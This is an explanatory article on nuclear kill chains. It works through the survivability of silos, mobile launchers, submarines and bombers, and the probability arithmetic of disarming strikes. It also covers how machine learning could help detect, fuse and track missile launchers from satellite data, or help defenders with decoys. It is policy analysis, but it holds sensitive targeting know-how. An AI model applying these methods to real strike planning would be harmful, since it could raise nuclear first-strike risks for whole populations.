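# Nuclear kill chains and AI: finding, tracking and striking hidden nuclear weapons, and the effect on first-strike stability

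## What is a kill chain, and why does nuclear deterrence depend on breaking it?

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate with nuclear weapons. The threat is credible only if some of those weapons would survive the attack, so even a large arsenal deters little if an attack could destroy all of it. Strategists therefore pay most attention to the second-strike force, the nuclear weapons a state could still use after absorbing a first strike. They judge this force by its survivability, the share or number of a state's weapons they expect to remain usable after an attack.

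To destroy a weapon, an attacker has to find it, identify and locate it precisely, track it, aim something at it, hit it and check the result. Military planners call this sequence a kill chain. Each step depends on the one before it. A second-strike force survives because the chain fails at some step for at least some of its weapons, and much of nuclear force design consists of choosing which step should fail.

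A counterforce strike is an attack on an opponent's nuclear weapons rather than its cities or economy. Some counterforce strikes are meant only for damage limitation. If nuclear war has already begun or looks certain, a state may want to destroy whatever enemy weapons it can reach so that fewer of them land on its own territory. A disarming strike aims to leave the opponent unable to retaliate with serious effect. In *Artificial Intelligence, the Final Piece to the Counterforce Puzzle?*, Loss (2019) set the strictest requirement for such a strike, that the attacker be certain of destroying or disabling every weapon, because a single surviving warhead could do unacceptable damage. Loss also granted that a leader who believed an enemy attack was imminent might settle for less. Even then, the attacker needs its kill chain to work against nearly all of the defender's nuclear weapons at nearly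 the same time.

### How nuclear forces survive

Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, political scientists who have argued that arsenals are becoming easier to destroy, list three strategies for survival in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017): hardening, concealment and redundancy. They treat movement as part of concealment, but the two are worth separating because a parked missile can be well hidden and a moving one can be in plain view. A state can also get its weapons into the air before the attack lands. That makes four protections: hardening, concealment, movement and launch before impact. Redundancy, meaning large and varied forces, backs up all four.

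Hardening protects missile silos, which are underground shafts of reinforced concrete that each hold one missile ready to fire. Silos can't stay hidden for long because satellites can photograph their construction. A silo's survival depends on the attacker's warhead landing too far away to crush it, which has become less likely. Lieber and Press estimate that a warhead from a US submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 percent chance by 2017. The chance rose because missile guidance and submarine navigation became more accurate.

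In the late 1970s, American planners worried that accurate Soviet missiles would soon threaten US silos, and they looked for somewhere else to put a new ten-warhead missile, the MX. The Office of Technology Assessment's *MX Missile Basing* (1981), a study for Congress, compared eleven options. The plan then under development, which was never carried out, would have moved 200 missiles among 4,600 visible shelters while keeping secret which shelters held them. Soviet planners would have had to aim at least one warhead at every shelter, or 23 for each missile. The plan relied on concealment without much movement, and it had two weaknesses. It would fail if the Soviet Union learned which shelters held the missiles, and the Soviet Union could respond by building more warheads. Based on the trends of the time, the office calculated that the United States would need about 350 missiles and 8,250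 shelters by 1990.

Movement protects mobile launchers, the heavy vehicles that carry a ballistic missile, raise it upright and fire it (often called TELs, for transporter-erector-launchers). Russia, China and North Korea all have them. Bracken (2020), in *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles*, wrote that nearly every nuclear state except the United States had preferred mobile missiles since the 1990s because fixed sites were vulnerable to precision attack. This slightly overstates the shift, since Britain keeps its entire nuclear force on submarines, but the reason holds for the states that did make it. However, movement protects a launcher only once it has left its base, and Bracken also noted that no country had ever sent out its whole mobile force from its peacetime bases. A surprise attack would catch many launchers in their garrisons, and even private analysts with commercial satellite images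 know where some of those garrisons are.

Missile submarines, often called SSBNs, combine mobility with the best concealment available. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute in Washington, explained on the 80,000 Hours podcast why they are so hard to find. The search area can cover tens of millions of square miles. Seawater is almost opaque to radar and other electromagnetic waves, so searchers must rely mostly on sound, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with one another underwater. A submarine in port is easy to locate and destroy, so a country's survivable submarines are the ones at sea on a given day.

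Bombers are soft targets too, and they sit at airfields whose locations are known. They survive by scattering to other airfields during a crisis or by taking off on warning of an attack. The Office of Technology Assessment studied an extreme version of this approach for the MX, in which large aircraft would carry the missiles and drop them for launch in mid-air. The scheme worked in theory if the crews received prompt warning and took off immediately. But if the Soviet Union then destroyed every airfield where the planes could refuel, the president would have five or six hours to launch the missiles or lose them.

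Silo-based missiles can also escape an attack if they are launched before it arrives. Satellites with infrared sensors detect the hot exhaust of an attacking missile soon after it lifts off. This gives a state the option to disperse its forces or launch them before enemy warheads detonate (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024, *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*). Launching missiles in response to such a detection is called launch on warning. A land-based missile takes less than thirty minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China, and detection and consultation take up part of that time. In 1981, the Office of Technology Assessment found launch on warning technically feasible but noted that a president would have a few minutes to decide, based on information from remote sensors. Unlike a bomber, a ballistic missile launched on a mistaken warning cannot turn back.

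No single protection has to be perfect if a state uses several. The United States relies on silos, submarines and bombers, and an attacker would need to defeat all of them in one operation. The strategist Bernard Brodie, whom Loss quotes, thought in 1978 that no sensible opponent would attack American land-based missiles unless it was highly confident of also destroying most of the other retaliatory forces.

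### The six links

The vocabulary of the kill chain comes from the US Air Force and from conventional air war. In October 1996 General Ronald Fogleman, then its chief of staff, predicted that by about 2025 armed forces would be able to "find, fix or track, and target" any moving object on land or sea. Air Force Magazine (1997) reported the speech as part of a new strategic plan. The phrase became an unofficial slogan, and the Air Force later added "engage" and "assess", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000). By then the service had tried a similar process over Kosovo. Commanders redirected U-2 reconnaissance aircraft in flight, analysts in California read the pictures, and a command centre in Italy passed targets to aircraft already circling nearby. The process sometimes took as little as 12 minutes.

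The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* now formally defines the links. As an example, suppose that during a crisis a mobile launcher leaves its garrison at night and heads for a forest.

*Find* means detecting something that might be a target. A satellite with synthetic-aperture radar, which forms images in darkness and through cloud, passes over the road, and an analyst or a program detects an object of about the right length. This step provides only a possible target, with a rough location and a definite time. The Air Force tells its planners not to send out sensors without some idea of what they may collect, so the hunters need to know the garrisons, the usable roads and the likely hiding places beforehand.

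To *fix* the target, the hunters point a better sensor at that place before the vehicle leaves. They must confirm that it is a missile launcher rather than a fuel tanker or a decoy, and locate it precisely enough for a weapon to hit it. They also estimate how long it will stay vulnerable.

*Track* keeps the launcher's confirmed identity and position up to date. The launcher is still driving, and at 40 kilometres an hour it can be ten kilometres away in a quarter of an hour. The area of uncertainty (the area in which it may be) grows with every minute that no sensor is watching. If the hunters lose the launcher, they have to fix it again and perhaps find it again first.

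*Target* is the decision link, in which planners choose a weapon and an aim point, check the legal and political restrictions, and obtain approval. They need trackers to predict where the target will be as well as report where it is, because it may move before the weapon arrives. The Air Force warns that this link can take the longest even in ordinary operations. A disarming strike would also require a national leader to approve an attack on a whole arsenal at once.

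To *engage*, the attacker sends the order, the crew receives and understands it, and the weapon flies. If the weapon is an intercontinental missile, the target launcher may have close to half an hour to keep moving. The attacker must then either keep tracking the launcher and be able to correct the missile's aim, or have enough warheads to destroy every place the launcher could have reached.

*Assess* means using the time and place of impact to look at the target again and judge whether the launcher is destroyed. This can be slow. After the Kosovo war, NATO had to send experts to the sites to tell wrecked vehicles from decoys before it could finish counting the Serbian armour it had destroyed. An air force in a long campaign can return to a missed target the next day, but in a disarming strike the second attempt has to come before the surviving launcher fires.

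In practice the links overlap. An armed drone may find and fix a vehicle in the same minute, and planners can seek approval while tracking continues. After confirming a target, the hunters can also search recorded sensor data to trace it back to its base. But each link still depends on what the others supply, and a fast link cannot make up for a missing one. General John Jumper, who ran the Air Force's combat command in 2000, made this point about intelligence gathering when he told his colleagues that "no target ever died in the collection process".

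### Where each weapon breaks the chain

U.S. Air Force planners distinguish deliberate targeting, which is planned days ahead against known targets, from dynamic targeting, which deals with targets that appear during the fighting. Both follow essentially the same steps, but dynamic targeting leaves less time for them. Nuclear forces fall into two similar groups.

| Weapon | What the attacker knows beforehand | Main protection | Links that decide its survival |
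|---|---|---|---|
| Missile in a silo | Exact position | Hardening; launch on warning | Engage, assess |
| Mobile launcher in the field | Garrison and road network | Movement and concealment | Find, fix, track |
| Missile submarine at sea | Home port | Concealment under water; movement | Find |
| Bomber on the ground | Air base | Taking off before impact | Engage |

An attacker can find, fix and track a silo years before a strike, so the defender has to break the kill chain at a later link, either by making the silo hard to destroy or by launching the missile before the warhead arrives. The MX shelters would have given the defender a chance to break the chain earlier, at the fix link, because Soviet planners would have known where every shelter was but not which ones held a missile.

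A submarine's defence depends almost entirely on breaking the find link. If an enemy locates it and stays with it, the crew can do little except try to slip away again. A satellite may well glimpse a mobile launcher, whose safety then depends on whether the enemy can firmly identify it and track it without interruption. A bomber's survival depends on whether its crew can take off before the incoming warhead arrives.

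So an improvement in one link threatens only some weapons. More accurate warheads endanger silos but don't help locate submarines. Better radar satellites make launchers on roads much more vulnerable but barely affect silos, whose positions are already known.

### The two roles of AI

Artificial intelligence can help either side. For the attacker, it could strengthen links in the kill chain, most clearly by sorting through data. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the United States probably collects more data from satellites, aircraft and intercepted signals than its analysts can process. A machine-learning system, which learns patterns from examples, could train on pictures of launchers (China shows its own in public parades) and then search the backlog for them. If the system narrowed down where a launcher might be, the attacker would have a smaller area to bombard. In 2000 the Air Force's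 chief of staff, General Michael Ryan, was already looking forward to algorithms that would merge data from different sensors so that targets "just leap out at you".

AI could help the defender break links in the kill chain. Fetter and Sankaran give the example of radio signals, which satellites can use to locate a launcher or a mobile command post. Generative AI, which produces new text, images or signals, could create false transmissions that are hard to tell from real ones, and the defender could field hundreds of cheap decoy transmitters for each real one. The attacker would then detect many transmitters but have great trouble fixing any of them.

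The attacker has the harder task. It needs every link to work against nearly every weapon, and the odds of that fall quickly as the number of links and weapons grows. The defender needs to break only one link for each of a few weapons, but it may not know which links the attacker has improved. Bracken observed that Cold War satellites could count missiles, with difficulty, whereas a satellite picture of a data centre doesn't show what the computers inside can do. A state may therefore overestimate or underestimate how safe its weapons are.

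Strategists consider the possible consequences for two kinds of stability. First-strike stability exists when neither side would gain enough from striking first to be tempted to do so in a crisis. Arms-race stability exists when neither side has a strong incentive to enlarge or change its forces in response to the other.

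## How do the odds at each link add up to the odds of disarming a country?

An attacker that is good at every link can still have a poor kill chain. Suppose that it succeeds nine times out of ten at each of the six links. Its chance of completing the whole chain against one target is 0.9 multiplied by itself six times, or 0.53, which is little better than a coin toss. In general, the chance P of success against one target is a product:

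P = p(find) × p(fix) × p(track) × p(target) × p(engage) × p(assess)

Each factor is a conditional probability, the chance that a link succeeds if every earlier link has succeeded. This matters because the links often depend on the same circumstances. If a camera satellite has just spotted a launcher through a gap in the clouds, the next satellite will probably have a clear view too, so the chance of fixing that launcher is higher than the average across all launchers and weather conditions. A planner who multiplied those averages would underestimate the chain's chance of success.

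The assess link differs slightly from the others in the product, because a wrecked launcher is out of the war whether or not the attacker confirms it. In this example, the attacker wrecks its target 59 percent of the time, and both wrecks it and knows it has done so 53 percent of the time. The difference matters when the attacker decides where to send its remaining warheads.

Because the factors multiply, improving a strong link achieves little while another link is weak. Suppose tracking works 30 percent of the time and each of the other five links works 90 percent of the time. The whole chain then works about 18 percent of the time. Perfecting the find link would raise that to 20 percent, while doubling tracking's success rate to 60 percent would raise it to 35 percent. An AI system that spots launchers in satellite pictures would therefore help this attacker little unless it also helped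 to keep them in view.

### From one launcher to a whole arsenal

If a disarming strike has probability P of destroying each of its N targets, independently of the others, the chance of destroying them all is P^N. The expected number of survivors, meaning the average if the attack were repeated many times, is N × (1 − P).

If an attacker has a 53 percent chance of destroying each weapon in an arsenal of 100, 47 weapons survive on average. At 99 percent per weapon, the average falls to one, but the chance of destroying all 100 is only 37 percent (0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times). There is also a 37 percent chance that exactly one weapon survives and a 26 percent chance that two or more do. For a 90 percent chance of destroying them all, the attacker needs about 99.9 percent per weapon. If six links are equally reliable, each can fail only about twice in 10,000 attempts to meet that requirement.

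The expected number of surviving weapons is the main measure for a strike meant to limit damage, while a disarming strike in Loss's strict sense is measured by the chance that none survive. Extra weapons help the defender on both measures. If the attacker has a 0.99 chance of destroying each weapon, doubling the arsenal from 100 to 200 doubles the expected survivors from one to two and cuts the chance of destroying them all from 37 to 13 percent. Against only 20 weapons, that chance would be 82 percent.

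Wu Riqiang, a specialist in nuclear strategy now at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argued in *Certainty of Uncertainty* that China's deterrent relies on "first strike uncertainty", meaning that the opponent must never feel confident that a disarming strike would succeed completely. Wu added that the uncertainty has to be high enough to deter, but arithmetic can't establish how high that is. A leader might be deterred by a 63 percent chance of nuclear retaliation, or by a chance as low as 10 percent.

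An attacker would also struggle to know its odds. To be 95 percent confident that its chain fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, it would need about 3,000 realistic trials in a row without a failure. No state can rehearse that often against another state's launchers. Fetter and Sankaran add that a defender may never use its full set of countermeasures in peacetime, so the attacker can't be sure that its recognition software would work against them. The attacker could learn from its mistakes during a long conventional war, but it would probably have no such chance before a nuclear one. An attacker that believes its chain succeeds 99.9 percent of the time may have one that succeeds only 95 percent of the time. Against 100 launchers, that would leave five survivors on average and a less than 1 percent chance of destroying all 100.

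The formula P^N also assumes that failures are independent, but some have a common cause. Suppose an attack on 100 weapons has a 99 percent chance of destroying them all and a 1 percent chance of destroying none, because of a single fault in the attacker's communications. The expected number of survivors is still one, but the chance of destroying every weapon is now 99 percent. A common cause of failure can therefore make a disarming strike look more promising while making its worst outcome far worse.

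Timing also multiplies the difficulty, because the attacker must have good information about many places at once. Satellites that photograph in visible light need daylight and fairly clear skies, which they have over land about 30 percent of the time. If four places each had an independent 30 percent chance of being visible, all four would be visible together 0.8 percent of the time. Fetter and Sankaran checked hourly weather records for 2021 at two American submarine bases and two bomber bases. Even these large, fixed sites, whose positions are well known, were all visible in only 64 of the year's 8,760 hours, or 0.7 percent, and three of the four were visible in less than 10 percent. The close match with the multiplied figure is partly luck, since the bases share much of their daylight and have different climates, but the chance of seeing every site at once does fall steeply as sites are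 added.

### Backups and what they share

An attacker can strengthen a weak link by giving it several independent ways to succeed. If any one of several sensors is enough to find a target, the link fails only when all of them miss. Its chance of success is then

1 − ∏(1 − s)

where s is the chance that a given sensor detects the target, and ∏ means that the terms for all the sensors are multiplied together. One sensor with a 70 percent chance gives 0.70, two give 0.91 and three give 0.97. The same reasoning applies to weapons. If one warhead has an 80 percent chance of destroying a silo, two that miss for unrelated reasons have a 96 percent chance.

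The gain depends on the sensors failing for unrelated reasons. If they all send their data through one relay, which works with probability c, the chance for the link becomes c × [1 − ∏(1 − s)], which cannot rise above c however many sensors are added. With a relay that works 90 percent of the time, three sensors give 0.88 and ten give 0.90.

Cloud, for example, is a weakness that all camera satellites share. A hundred of them over an overcast valley reveal no more than one would, which is why Fetter and Sankaran conclude that even continuous optical coverage should not seriously threaten nuclear forces. Adding a radar satellite helps more than adding another camera satellite because radar works through cloud.

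Satellite networks are becoming harder to knock out. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that with 30,000 Starlink-type communication satellites in low orbit, about two dozen would be high above the horizon at any point on Earth, and the operator could launch replacements for those it lost. An attacker using such a network would have backups for its data link if it lost individual satellites, but those backups would help much less against a fault in software that every satellite runs.

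Recognition software may be the most important shared weakness in a chain that relies on AI. If one model examines the pictures from every satellite, a disguise that fools it once will probably fool it every time, however many satellites are overhead. Separate models could reduce the risk, but they may well make the same mistakes if developers trained them all on the same peacetime pictures of launchers.

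The defender's main advantage is that the odds multiply, so weakening one link weakens the whole chain. If the defender cuts the attacker's chance of tracking from 0.9 to 0.1 and the other five links stay the same, the chance that the whole chain works drops from 0.53 to 0.06. Even if the attacker then perfected the other five links, that chance would rise only to 0.10, because a chain can never be more reliable than its weakest link. The defender gets this advantage only if the attacker has no other way to carry out the weakened link. Jamming radar satellites, for example, does not break the tracking link if the attacker can still follow launchers by their radio signals or with sensors that agents planted along the roads.

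Attackers can also make up for weakness at one link with strength at another, for example by using extra warheads when they lose track of a launcher. The number of extra warheads they need depends on how long the launcher has been out of sight.

### What a delay costs

A vehicle that can drive in any direction at speed v for a time t may end up anywhere within a circle of radius vt, which has an area of πv²t². For a launcher moving at 40 kilometres an hour, the circle covers 314 square kilometres after a quarter of an hour, 1,257 after half an hour and more than 5,000 after an hour. Each doubling of the delay quadruples the area that sensors must search again, or the number of warheads needed to cover it.

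Because the search area grows with the square of the delay, shortening the delay shrinks the area by a larger proportion, but the attacker can shorten only the part it controls. Suppose analysts need ten minutes to confirm a launcher's location and obtain approval, and a missile then flies for thirty. The launcher has forty minutes to move, so it could be anywhere within about 2,230 square kilometres. If AI cut the ten minutes to one, the area would shrink to about 1,340 square kilometres. This tenfold increase in the analysts' speed would give a useful 40 percent reduction in area, but the missile's flight would then account for thirty of the remaining thirty-one minutes, which faster analysis cannot shorten.

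A launcher that must stay on a single road can only be within a stretch of length 2vt, which is 20 kilometres after a quarter of an hour and 40 after half an hour, so doubling the delay only doubles the length of road to search. If the hunters saw which way the launcher was heading, and it can't easily turn round, they can halve that length. But each junction adds another road to search. In a region with half a kilometre of usable road for each square kilometre of land, the circle the launcher could be in contains about 157 kilometres of road after a quarter of an hour and about 630 after half an hour. The launcher can't reach all of that, since roads bend, but in a dense network the length of road within reach grows almost as fast as the area. Off-road ability is therefore most valuable to a defender where there are few roads.

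These formulas give the largest possible area. A launcher may stay parked under a bridge for the whole interval, but the attacker can't assume it will. A sample grant proposal from the Stanton Foundation (2021) describes how a careful defender would exploit this by keeping its launchers still while a sensor was overhead and moving them only during gaps in coverage, so that the attacker's uncertainty grew steadily with each gap.

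Shorter gaps between observations leave a launcher less time to move, which reduces the area to search. Fetter and Sankaran cite a 2007 design for 21 radar satellites that could image a requested place after seven minutes on average. In that time, a launcher moving at 40 kilometres an hour could reach any point within an area of about 68 square kilometres. Tracking a launcher continuously, however, requires many handovers between satellites, and the target can be lost at each one. *U.S. strategy of damage limitation vis-à-vis China* (Li and Wu, 2024) describes designs from the 2000s in which some twenty satellites would carry radars that detect moving vehicles by the change in frequency of the returning signal. Each satellite could follow a launcher for more than ten minutes before handing it to another. If each turn lasted 15 minutes, a day of tracking would take 96 handovers. At 99 percent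 reliability per handover, the chance of tracking one launcher for the whole day would be 38 percent. The method also filters out stationary objects, so a launcher that parks disappears from it, and finding it again requires an ordinary radar image.

MacDonald's 2021 MIT doctoral thesis, *Hide and Seek*, combined these pieces into one calculation. MacDonald simulated constellations of radar satellites, modelled the hunter's uncertainty about each launcher's location, and spread warheads to cover the whole area where the launcher could be. The tracking required at least 50 satellites, and cheap countermeasures could defeat it.

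### Two calculations for China

China is the usual test case because its arsenal has been small enough for a disarming strike to be imaginable. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Wu (2020) built a simplified nuclear exchange model, which calculates what a country would have left to fire after a first strike. Wu applied it to China's forces facing the Soviet Union in 1984 and the United States in 2000 and 2010. In the model, mobile launchers leave their garrisons for underground sites elsewhere during a crisis. The attacker therefore has several chances to detect each launcher, and the probability of detection is one of the main inputs.

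Wu found that China's ability to retaliate was "far from assured" and had been for decades, although many strategists hold that deterrence requires certain retaliation. Wu concluded that China sets a very low standard for effective deterrence. In *Merits of Uncertainty*, a Belfer Center seminar abstract, Wu attributed this to a philosophy that relies on the taboo against using nuclear weapons and puts political control of them ahead of survivability. The inference goes beyond the model, because a count of surviving missiles cannot show whether China's leaders chose a small margin or lacked the means for a larger one.

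The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, used Wu's model after China began building hundreds of silos. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* estimates how an American strike would affect China's forces as they were in 2025 and as they might be in 2035.

In the calculation for 2025, no Chinese silo is expected to survive an attack by accurate American submarine-launched warheads. For 2035, with about 350 new silos, at most two or three missiles are expected to survive. CSIS describes those silo fields as fully loaded with armed missiles, although a note to its chart assumes that only half the missiles carry warheads in peacetime. The United States would destroy each silo with a probability of just over 99 percent if all the missiles are armed, or 98 to 99 percent if only half are.

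Even with these odds, an attacker couldn't be confident of disarming the country. If failures are independent, an average of two survivors implies a 14 percent chance of none, and an average of three implies a 5 percent chance. The strike also depends on the missiles still being in their silos when the warheads arrive. CSIS makes an exception for the case where China learns to launch under attack and builds a better warning system than the three satellites CSIS says it has.

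Mobile launchers fare badly in the same calculation if the strike catches them in their peacetime garrisons, but better if they are on high alert. CSIS estimates that an American strike in the 2030s could reduce even a much larger mobile force to at most 22 launchers with fewer than 30 working warheads. This estimate assumes that American surveillance keeps improving and that Chinese planners stay cautious about how many of their warheads would work.

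That result fails outright as a disarming strike. CSIS gives each surviving warhead a yield of 425 kilotons and calls 30 of them devastating for American cities. The strike could still be significant as damage limitation, because missile defences would face far fewer warheads. Li and Wu put the American homeland system at 44 to 64 interceptors. At four interceptors per warhead, 64 could engage 16 warheads. If 29 warheads were incoming and every engagement succeeded, 13 would still get through.

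CSIS also doubts that the United States could mount such a strike. If the United States kept half of its deployed arsenal in reserve against Russia, an attack on China would use too many warheads. Conventional cruise missiles would have to make up the difference, but a war might already have depleted them, and they lack the range to reach silo fields deep in China. The survivor counts therefore describe what the weapons could do if a president committed enough of them.

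### How much depends on the chance of detection

CSIS derived its detection probabilities for mobile launchers from Wu's study but did not list them in its article. To see how much such numbers can matter, suppose 100 launchers leave their garrisons and the attacker has three independent chances to detect each one: as it leaves, on the road and at its hiding place. A launcher escapes detection only if the attacker misses it all three times.

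| Chance of detection at each opportunity | Expected survivors if every detected launcher is destroyed | Chance that none survives | Expected survivors if 5% of detected launchers escape destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 34.3 | Almost zero | 37.6 |
| 50% | 12.5 | Almost zero | 16.9 |
| 70% | 2.7 | 6% | 7.6 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 45% | 5.8 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 90% | 5.1 |

As detection rises from 50 to 80 percent, a range over which experts could easily disagree, the expected number of surviving launchers falls from more than twelve to less than one. In the last column, one detected launcher in twenty escapes because a warhead fails or arrives late, so about five survive however good the sensors become. With 90 percent detection, that failure rate cuts the chance of destroying every launcher from 90 percent to about half of 1 percent.

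The same reasoning shows roughly how much the figure of 22 surviving launchers could change. If the attacker had three independent opportunities to detect each launcher, and all the survivors were launchers it missed, halving the chance of a miss at each opportunity would cut the survivors from 22 to about three. Raising that chance by a quarter would increase them to about 43. Wu's model may be less sensitive than this, but no one can treat 22 as a precise forecast without knowing how far the detection estimates could be wrong.

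Li and Wu reach a similar view by comparing the two arsenals, which they put at 5,244 American warheads and 500 Chinese ones. They argue that the gap is so large that changing either total by half would make little difference to the outcome of an American first strike, which depends more on what American intelligence can find. The table supports them on the expected number of survivors. Halving the number of launchers only halves the survivors, whereas raising detection from 50 to 70 percent cuts them by almost four fifths. But the number of launchers still matters to an attacker that wants no survivors. At 80 percent detection, doubling the launchers from 100 to 200 would reduce its chance of destroying them all from 45 to 20 percent.

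The assumption that the three opportunities are independent matters as much as the detection figure. If a new kind of camouflage makes the attacker's recognition software miss the same launchers every time, three looks at 70 percent find no more launchers than one look would, and 30 survive instead of about three.

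## Can AI find and follow missile launchers on land?

In a disarming strike, the number of launchers that survive depends more on the attacker's chance of detecting each one than on almost anything else. AI can raise that chance by making better use of sensor data, but it can't help where sensors have recorded nothing useful.

### What the sensors can detect

Optical satellites can photograph the ground only in daylight and clear weather. In 2024, according to Fetter and Sankaran, the American company Planet had more than 150 shoebox-sized Dove satellites that photographed the whole Earth every day at a resolution of 4 metres. A missile launcher is roughly 20 metres long and 3 metres wide, so it would appear about five pixels long and less than one wide. Planet's 21 larger SkySats could photograph a chosen place six times a day on average, at a resolution of half a metre. At that resolution,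 the same launcher would measure about 40 pixels by 6, enough to show its general shape. Planet planned to increase the number of visits to as many as 30 a day, which would still leave an average of 48 minutes between visits and wouldn't help at night.

Radar satellites work at night and through cloud, but they must divide their time between modes. Synthetic-aperture radar can scan a wide strip coarsely or a small area in fine detail, and works best on things that stay still. To detect moving vehicles, a satellite switches to ground moving target indication (GMTI), the frequency-shift method in the designs that Li and Wu describe. The shift is tiny because a launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour has only 0.15 percent of the speed of the satellite, which moves at about 7.5 kilometres per second. Canada's RADARSAT-2, launched in the 2000s, could nevertheless detect cars moving as slowly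 as 8 kilometres an hour. GMTI shows a vehicle as a moving point rather than a picture. Lieber and Press, in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), judged that such data could show that a vehicle was the size of a truck. Telling whether the truck is a launcher requires a more detailed look, often from a different sensor.

Aircraft and drones fly much closer to the ground and can watch one area for hours. The US Air Force did this with JSTARS, a fleet of 16 radar planes it has since retired. In the Air & Space Forces Association panel *Moving Target Indications from Space* (2026), General Gregory Gagnon, who leads the Space Force's Combat Forces Command, said the fleet had only two permanent detachments abroad, each able to watch an area about the size of West Virginia for eight to ten hours at a time. He added that such planes would not survive near China's coast at the start of a war.

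Signals intelligence can locate a launcher or command post by its radio transmissions. Several satellites receive the same signal, and computers work out where it came from. This can cover a large area cheaply, but only if the crew transmits something distinctive. Lieber and Press also point to sensors that agents can hide beside a road junction. The sensors may work for months or years and can record a passing launcher in any weather, but agents must first plant them on the right road.

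### American plans up to 2026

The figures in Fetter and Sankaran stop in 2024. That year the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which builds and operates American spy satellites, launched the first satellites of a large new constellation. It later had nearly 200 in orbit, the largest fleet run by any government, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *NRO’s Proliferated Satellite Constellation Outperforming Expectations*. Some carry communications equipment, so fewer than 200 can look for vehicles. Dan Stewart, a former senior NRO official, told an Air & Space Forces Association panel that the agency had launched more than 200 by February 2026.

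The United States is still developing satellites designed specifically to track vehicles. In August 2025 the Space Force told Breaking Defense (2025) that satellites due for launch over the following year could "enable" this work, but that it had not built them for that purpose. Stewart said in February 2026 that a ground-tracking demonstration would launch later that year. The intended targets include tanks, trucks and mobile missile launchers, according to SpaceNews' *Pentagon budget affirms Space Force role tracking moving targets from orbit*.

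The Space Force activated a squadron for this mission on 31 July 2026. The military's announcement, *Space Delta 7 Activates 77th Surveillance Squadron* (Ayre, 2026), describes a planned constellation of hundreds of satellites that would watch ground, air and sea targets continuously and in real time. Nobody has yet demonstrated such a system. Procurement funding for ground tracking would rise from $154 million in 2026 to $1.02 billion in 2027 under the president's budget request, according to the Space Force Association's *The Presidential Budget Request for FY2027 asks for nearly double the funding*. The Space Force requested about seven times as much to buy satellites that track aircraft, according to Defense Daily's *Space Force Requests More Than $8 Billion For Space-Based AMTI*. Classified budgets may contain more for both.

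### What machine learning adds

Machine learning can help with four tasks in finding and following missile launchers, the first of which is detecting them in images. Developers train a neural network on many labelled pictures, adjusting its weights until its answers match the labels. The trained network then scores each piece of a satellite picture for its resemblance to a launcher. Operators choose the score that triggers an alarm. A lower setting means fewer missed launchers but more false alarms. Stewart described the output of the new satellites as "a mountain of data" that would overwhelm the agencies without this kind of automation.

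The next task is fusion, working out which detections from different sensors belong to the same vehicle. Suppose a radar satellite detects a truck-sized object heading north at 2.10 a.m., a signals satellite locates a military transmission nearby at 2.14, and a camera photographs a covered vehicle in a clearing at dawn. A fusion program checks whether one vehicle could have travelled between those points in the time available. If so, the three weak clues may together be strong evidence. But if the program wrongly combines detections of two vehicles into one track, the searchers may follow a timber lorry and lose the launcher.

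Machine learning can also look for patterns in past movements, such as the roads launchers use, the vehicles that escort them and the places where they stop. It can use these patterns to estimate where a missing launcher is likely to be. The Stanton Foundation's sample proposal explains that a search can improve this estimate even when it finds nothing. Suppose a launcher is equally likely to be on any of four roads, and a sensor that detects launchers 90 percent of the time searches one road and finds nothing. The chance that the launcher is on that road falls from 25 percent to about 3 percent, and the chance for each of the others rises to about 32 percent. The method's weakness is that most of the data comes from peacetime exercises, and nobody has a record of a full wartime dispersal.

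Tasking means deciding where to point the next sensor. In the example of the four roads, the obvious choice is one of the three unsearched roads. The decision is harder with hundreds of satellites, thousands of suspicious vehicles and only minutes before each vehicle moves on. Gagnon said that the Space Force was working with the intelligence agencies to automate these decisions because people could not make them quickly enough. Bracken considers this one of AI's most important roles. In the Cold War, satellites and aircraft observed a target only occasionally. Bracken expects drones, hacked computers, phone tracking, security cameras and informants to "touch" a target again and again, which will require AI to direct them all and combine their reports.

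### The false-alarm problem

Even a very accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when its targets are rare. Suppose a country has 10 million vehicles, of which 100 are missile launchers, and a detector flags 99 percent of the launchers and 0.1 percent of the other vehicles. It would find 99 launchers but also flag about 10,000 other vehicles, so only about one alarm in a hundred would be real.

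The attacker can't bomb every suspected launcher, because that would take nearly twice as many warheads as Li and Wu count in the American arsenal. Human analysts could check the alarms, but 100 analysts spending one minute on each would need about 100 minutes. By then, a launcher travelling at 40 kilometres an hour could be 67 kilometres away, and new satellite pictures would have set off thousands more alarms.

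A second sensor can solve most of this problem if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. Suppose it is equally accurate and the attacker counts only vehicles that both sensors flag. The second sensor then confirms 98 of the 99 launchers and about 10 of the 10,000 ordinary vehicles that the first one flagged, so about 91 percent of the remaining alarms are real.

The same result follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. The odds that a randomly chosen vehicle is a launcher are about 1 to 100,000. An alarm is 990 times as likely for a launcher as for another vehicle (0.99 divided by 0.001), so each independent alarm multiplies the odds by 990:

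odds after two alarms = (1/100,000) × 990 × 990 ≈ 9.8 to 1

In practice, some ordinary vehicles will probably fool both sensors. A fuel tanker may resemble a launcher in a photograph, with about the same length and number of axles, and also have a similar radar echo. If one in ten of the ordinary vehicles that fooled the first sensor also fools the second, 1,000 false alarms remain instead of 10.

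| Search | Launchers flagged | Other vehicles flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor, 10 million vehicles | 99 | 10,000 | 1% |
| Two sensors must agree; unrelated mistakes | 98 | 10 | 91% |
| Two sensors must agree; a tenth of false alarms fool both | 98 | 1,000 | 9% |
| One sensor, only 100,000 vehicles near missile bases | 99 | 100 | 50% |

The last row assumes that every launcher is still in the area near the bases. Searching only that area cuts false alarms a hundredfold with the same detector. Peacetime intelligence about garrisons and roads is therefore very important to the hunt, and even a rough prediction of a launcher's movements can be valuable.

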